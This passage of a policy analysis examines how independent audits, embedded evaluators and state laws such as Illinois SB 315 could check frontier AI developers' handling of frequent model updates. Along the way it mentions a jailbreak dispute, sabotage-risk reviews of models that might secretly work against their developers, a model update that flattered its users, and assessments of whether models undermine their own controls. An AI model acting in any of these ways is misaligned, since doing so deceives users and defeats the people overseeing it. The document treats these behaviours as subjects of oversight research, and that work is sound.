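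Governments should sometimes withdraw a model despite these drawbacks. If a jailbreak let novices attack hospitals, losing the model for 18 days would be minor by comparison. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It has also proposed grading jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could use them, and how easily others could discover them. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. An independent body would need to check that evidence, but a published scale would at least let the government and the developer assess a jailbreak by the same criteria.

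## Would independent audits close the gaps?

During the dispute over Fable 5, outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's own tests to judge how serious the jailbreak was. They are in the same position with most updates, because the developer decides whether an update needs testing, runs the tests and chooses what to publish. An audit, in which an independent party examines a model or a company against stated criteria, could give outsiders some evidence in place of the developer's word, though how much depends on what the auditor examines.

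A model audit tests one model, for example by measuring how often it refuses harmful requests. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its own plan or the law requires. A reasoning review assesses whether the developer's evidence supports its claims about risk, such as the claim that an update is not "significantly more capable" than earlier models.

Suppose a developer promises to test every "major" update for dangerous biology skills, then never calls an update major. An auditor who tested the current model might find nothing wrong with it, and one who checked compliance would have to report that the developer had kept its promise. Only a reviewer who questioned the developer's reasoning would be likely to notice that its use of the word "major" had exempted every update from testing.

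The table applies the same approach to four problems. The answers come from analysis rather than testing, because nobody has run these audits on known failures.

| Problem (analysis) | Model audit | Compliance audit | Reasoning review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested an update | Finds it only if the auditor picks that version | Finds it if the plan required a test | Finds it only if the report under review covers the update |
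| The developer kept its results private | Misses it, though the auditor's own results may fill the gap | Finds it if the plan or the law required publication | Finds it if the reviewer can see unpublished results |
| The tested and served versions differ | Finds it if the auditor can test both | Finds it only if the plan requires version records | May find it if the reviewer asks which snapshot each score came from |
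| The trigger for re-testing is too weak | Misses it | Misses it, because the developer followed the trigger | Probably finds it |

OpenAI ran its severe-risk tests of o1 on a near-final checkpoint and said the later changes were incremental. A reviewer could have asked for evidence that those changes made no difference, but a compliance auditor could have objected only if OpenAI's plan had promised to test the released version.

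### A proposal to audit the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose combining all three kinds of audit. Auditors would use deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The paper has nearly fifty authors from universities, think tanks and organisations that evaluate AI.

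The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. This range is wider than that of most companies' safety frameworks, so an auditor could have examined the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. For each kind of risk, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The comparison with best practice matters when triggers are weak, because an auditor could criticise a rule even if the company had followed it.

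Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the organisation as well as its models. A model can do harm before its developer releases it, and a good test result means little if managers ignore it. Depending on the audit, auditors might therefore interview staff and inspect a model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of decisions.

Since audits differ in depth, the proposal grades them on four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4:

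- AAL-1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, and relies heavily on information from the company. It corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, so that they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
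- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would monitor the company continuously and could rule out significant deception by it.

The paper also acknowledges that updates may make an audit's conclusion misleading "within days or weeks", and recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds. A finding about the pharmacy assistant might apply only to one snapshot, one system prompt and one set of filters. If the provider moved the alias to a new snapshot, the finding would lapse automatically.

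Letting an audit lapse when one of its conditions fails is a better rule than letting it stand for a year, but somebody has to notice the failure. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically assess things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would continuously check for changes in a model's behaviour or configuration.

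### Cost, secrecy and who pays

Brundage and colleagues accept that audits are expensive, and deeper ones more so. They expect automation to reduce some of the expense and advise directing the deepest audits to where they matter most. Large developers could probably afford them. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in California's law, a $5 million audit would cost 1% of that revenue.

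Finding enough auditors may be harder. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits. They include METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their developers. To address this, the proposal would let auditors subcontract and form consortia, and would expand the field quickly without lowering its standards.

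Funding for evaluation has started to arrive. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But training people who understand how evaluations go wrong takes time, and the biggest developers are already competing for the same few people.

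Developers also worry that audits could expose their secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. An AI developer could let a few auditors read some documents on its premises, or give them summaries of the most sensitive ones. These precautions are necessary because attackers target auditors too. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

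Auditors are paid by the companies they examine, and the proposal appears to treat this as the most worrying objection. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle. The proposal calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on these companies. Until then, it recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry.

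Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows how hard it is to make an audit independent. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses. Accenture may still do careful work, but a reader of a favourable report could reasonably wonder whether the business relationship had influenced it.

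A bad audit could also be worse than none if it made customers less careful. The assurance levels partly address this, since readers of a report marked AAL-1 would know that the auditor had relied on the company for much of its information. Brundage and colleagues also want reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, reasoning and conclusions. This would help regulators and insurers, but many customers will read only the words "independently audited".

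The people who wrote the proposal also stand to benefit from it. Several work for organisations that sell or carry out evaluations, and their field would grow if governments adopted the plan. The proposal relies mainly on comparisons with industries such as finance and consumer products, because nobody yet has results showing that frontier AI audits reduce harm.

### What outside reviewers of Anthropic have published

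Anthropic's safety policy provides for a reasoning review and a compliance audit. The reasoning review examines one of the company's Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the report covers a model that could fully automate Anthropic's AI research or has dramatically accelerated AI progress, and if the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time.

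Anthropic is not known to have declared that any model meets the first condition, so the reviews it has already arranged appear to go beyond its minimum. In 2025 METR did a pilot review of a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might secretly work against its developer or users. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. METR agreed with the company's assessment of the risk.

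METR then reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the March version, found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the March one, and promised to update its review if any other changes affected its opinions. SecureBio has also published a pilot review of a Risk Report chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

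These are real checks by people who saw more than the public did. But when reviewing an update, they start from Anthropic's report and would have no particular reason to ask about a short-lived version it left out.

The third party that audits compliance each year could check, for example, whether the latest Risk Report came out within six months of the previous one. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result, and no such audit appears to be public.

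### Have the embedded evaluators arrived?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version of a model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's controls, which an outsider with an API account can't inspect.

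Anthropic's first team of outside evaluators is from METR, whose staff had begun to receive employee-like access by 15 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*. Six people have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

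Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly if it disagrees with a redaction. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter of the August Risk Report, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. This arrangement falls short of Anthropic's own policy for a full external review, which lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information.

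Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admitted the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic chose METR and the arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

OpenAI has moved more slowly and offered less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations:

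- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to investigate whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, which centre on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
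- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

The assessors get considerable access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assignment. But this is not the access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person.

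Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

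Rules about who may talk to whom matter because employees may be reluctant to speak to assessors. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, an employee who read about the case might now hesitate to tell an assessor that a test had been skipped.

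None of the four OpenAI assignments, as announced, examines routine updates to released models. Transluce's comes closest, because an update usually involves post-training and OpenAI may use the same tests for it. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed to find an update that was released untested, since its members can look at internal systems without being limited to a narrow assignment. But a team of six can't follow every update closely, and METR has not yet published a report from inside the company.

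### What the new audit rules require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that become large developers later will have 90 days before the requirement applies.

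Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the result. It is unclear whether a joint business group like Anthropic's with Accenture would count as a financial interest.

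Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read these on its premises and restrict the notes they take. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules address several objections to audits, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The Act's only duty specific to updates is the same as California's. A developer must produce a transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and as in California, the developer defines that term. The auditor can find that a developer failed to follow its own definition, but the developer can still pass if the definition is so narrow that no update meets it.

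The audit may also come late. Suppose a developer releases a modified model in early January 2028 without the required report. If an auditor examines the year 2028 and delivers the audit report at the end of February 2029, the public might first learn of the omission at the end of March 2029, nearly fifteen months after the release. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the Act shares its exclusions from "catastrophic risk" with the California and New York laws. A change that made a chatbot flatter its users would again fall outside that definition.

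SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Its 2025 text requires organisations applying for approval to explain how large an update must be before a model needs a new certificate. This comes closer than Illinois's law to a real rule on updates, because the certifier would set the threshold instead of the developer. A certifier might set a high threshold to attract business, so the state would need to check it. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them, but would not require anyone to audit an update.

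The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary and its pledge on audits sets no timetable for auditing models that have changed. Its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of fulfilling that pledge.

### Auditing a model that changes 26 times a year

Suppose a developer updates a model every two weeks. The table compares four ways to audit it.

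| Audit | What the auditor examines | Longest wait before anyone looks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit of the model | One version | A year | Ignores 25 versions |
| Annual audit of the change process | Records of any of the 26 updates | A year | Depends on complete records |
| Event-driven audit | Updates that meet a trigger | Days or weeks | Depends on who defines the trigger |
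| Continuous automated checks | Every version, with a fixed set of tests | Hours or days | Misses anything the tests don't measure |

If a developer updates its model 26 times a year, an annual audit covers a version that customers use for only about two weeks. If the developer skipped a promised safety test on 3 of those 26 updates, an auditor who picked one version at random would have a 12% chance of choosing one of the three. Even then, the auditor might find that the version behaved well and never learn that the developer had skipped the test.

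An auditor of the change process would ask for records showing what changed in each update, which tests the developer ran, the results and who approved the release. A random sample of eight records would have a 69% chance of including at least one of the three failures, and a sample of twelve would have an 86% chance. If the developer kept its records in a standard form, the auditor could probably read all 26, which would take far less time than testing 26 models.

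This only works if the list is complete. An auditor can check it against outside evidence, such as Chauvin and colleagues' single-token tests. If those tests showed a lasting change on 14 May and the developer had no record for that date, the auditor could ask what happened that day.

An audit of paperwork shows only that a developer ran its tests, not that the tests were any good, so the auditor should also repeat the tests on a few of the sampled versions. This requires the developer to keep old snapshots, which takes some storage but little computing power. The auditor could likewise check a declared change envelope, the area in which a developer said in advance that behaviour might change.

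Event-driven audits are the best way to deal with a large jump in ability. If a model learns to break into networks in March, its examination shouldn't wait for an audit scheduled for December. But if the developer decides what counts as an event, these audits have the same weakness as a plan that refers to "significant" changes, because the developer can decide that a change doesn't qualify.

### What happened to New York City's hiring audits

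New York City has more experience than most places with compulsory audits of algorithms. Its Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools, and employers must publish a summary of each audit and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but the law sets no pass mark.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers after enforcement began in 2023 and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

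The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their software fell outside the definition because a manager was involved. The investigators could not tell these employers from those ignoring the law, because employers do not have to publish why they think they are exempt.

Official enforcement did little to settle the matter, as a regulator with the power to act can evidently still miss most of what a more careful review would find. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

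Frontier AI should be easier to supervise in one respect, because it has only a few large developers and they are well known. But a developer can decide for itself that an update is not a "substantial" modification, much as an employer can decide that its tool is exempt. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring developers to list every update and briefly explain why any of them needs no new report. Auditors could then sample the exemptions as well as the reports. Illinois's law does not require such a list, but an auditor could probably request one under the clause that grants access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work.
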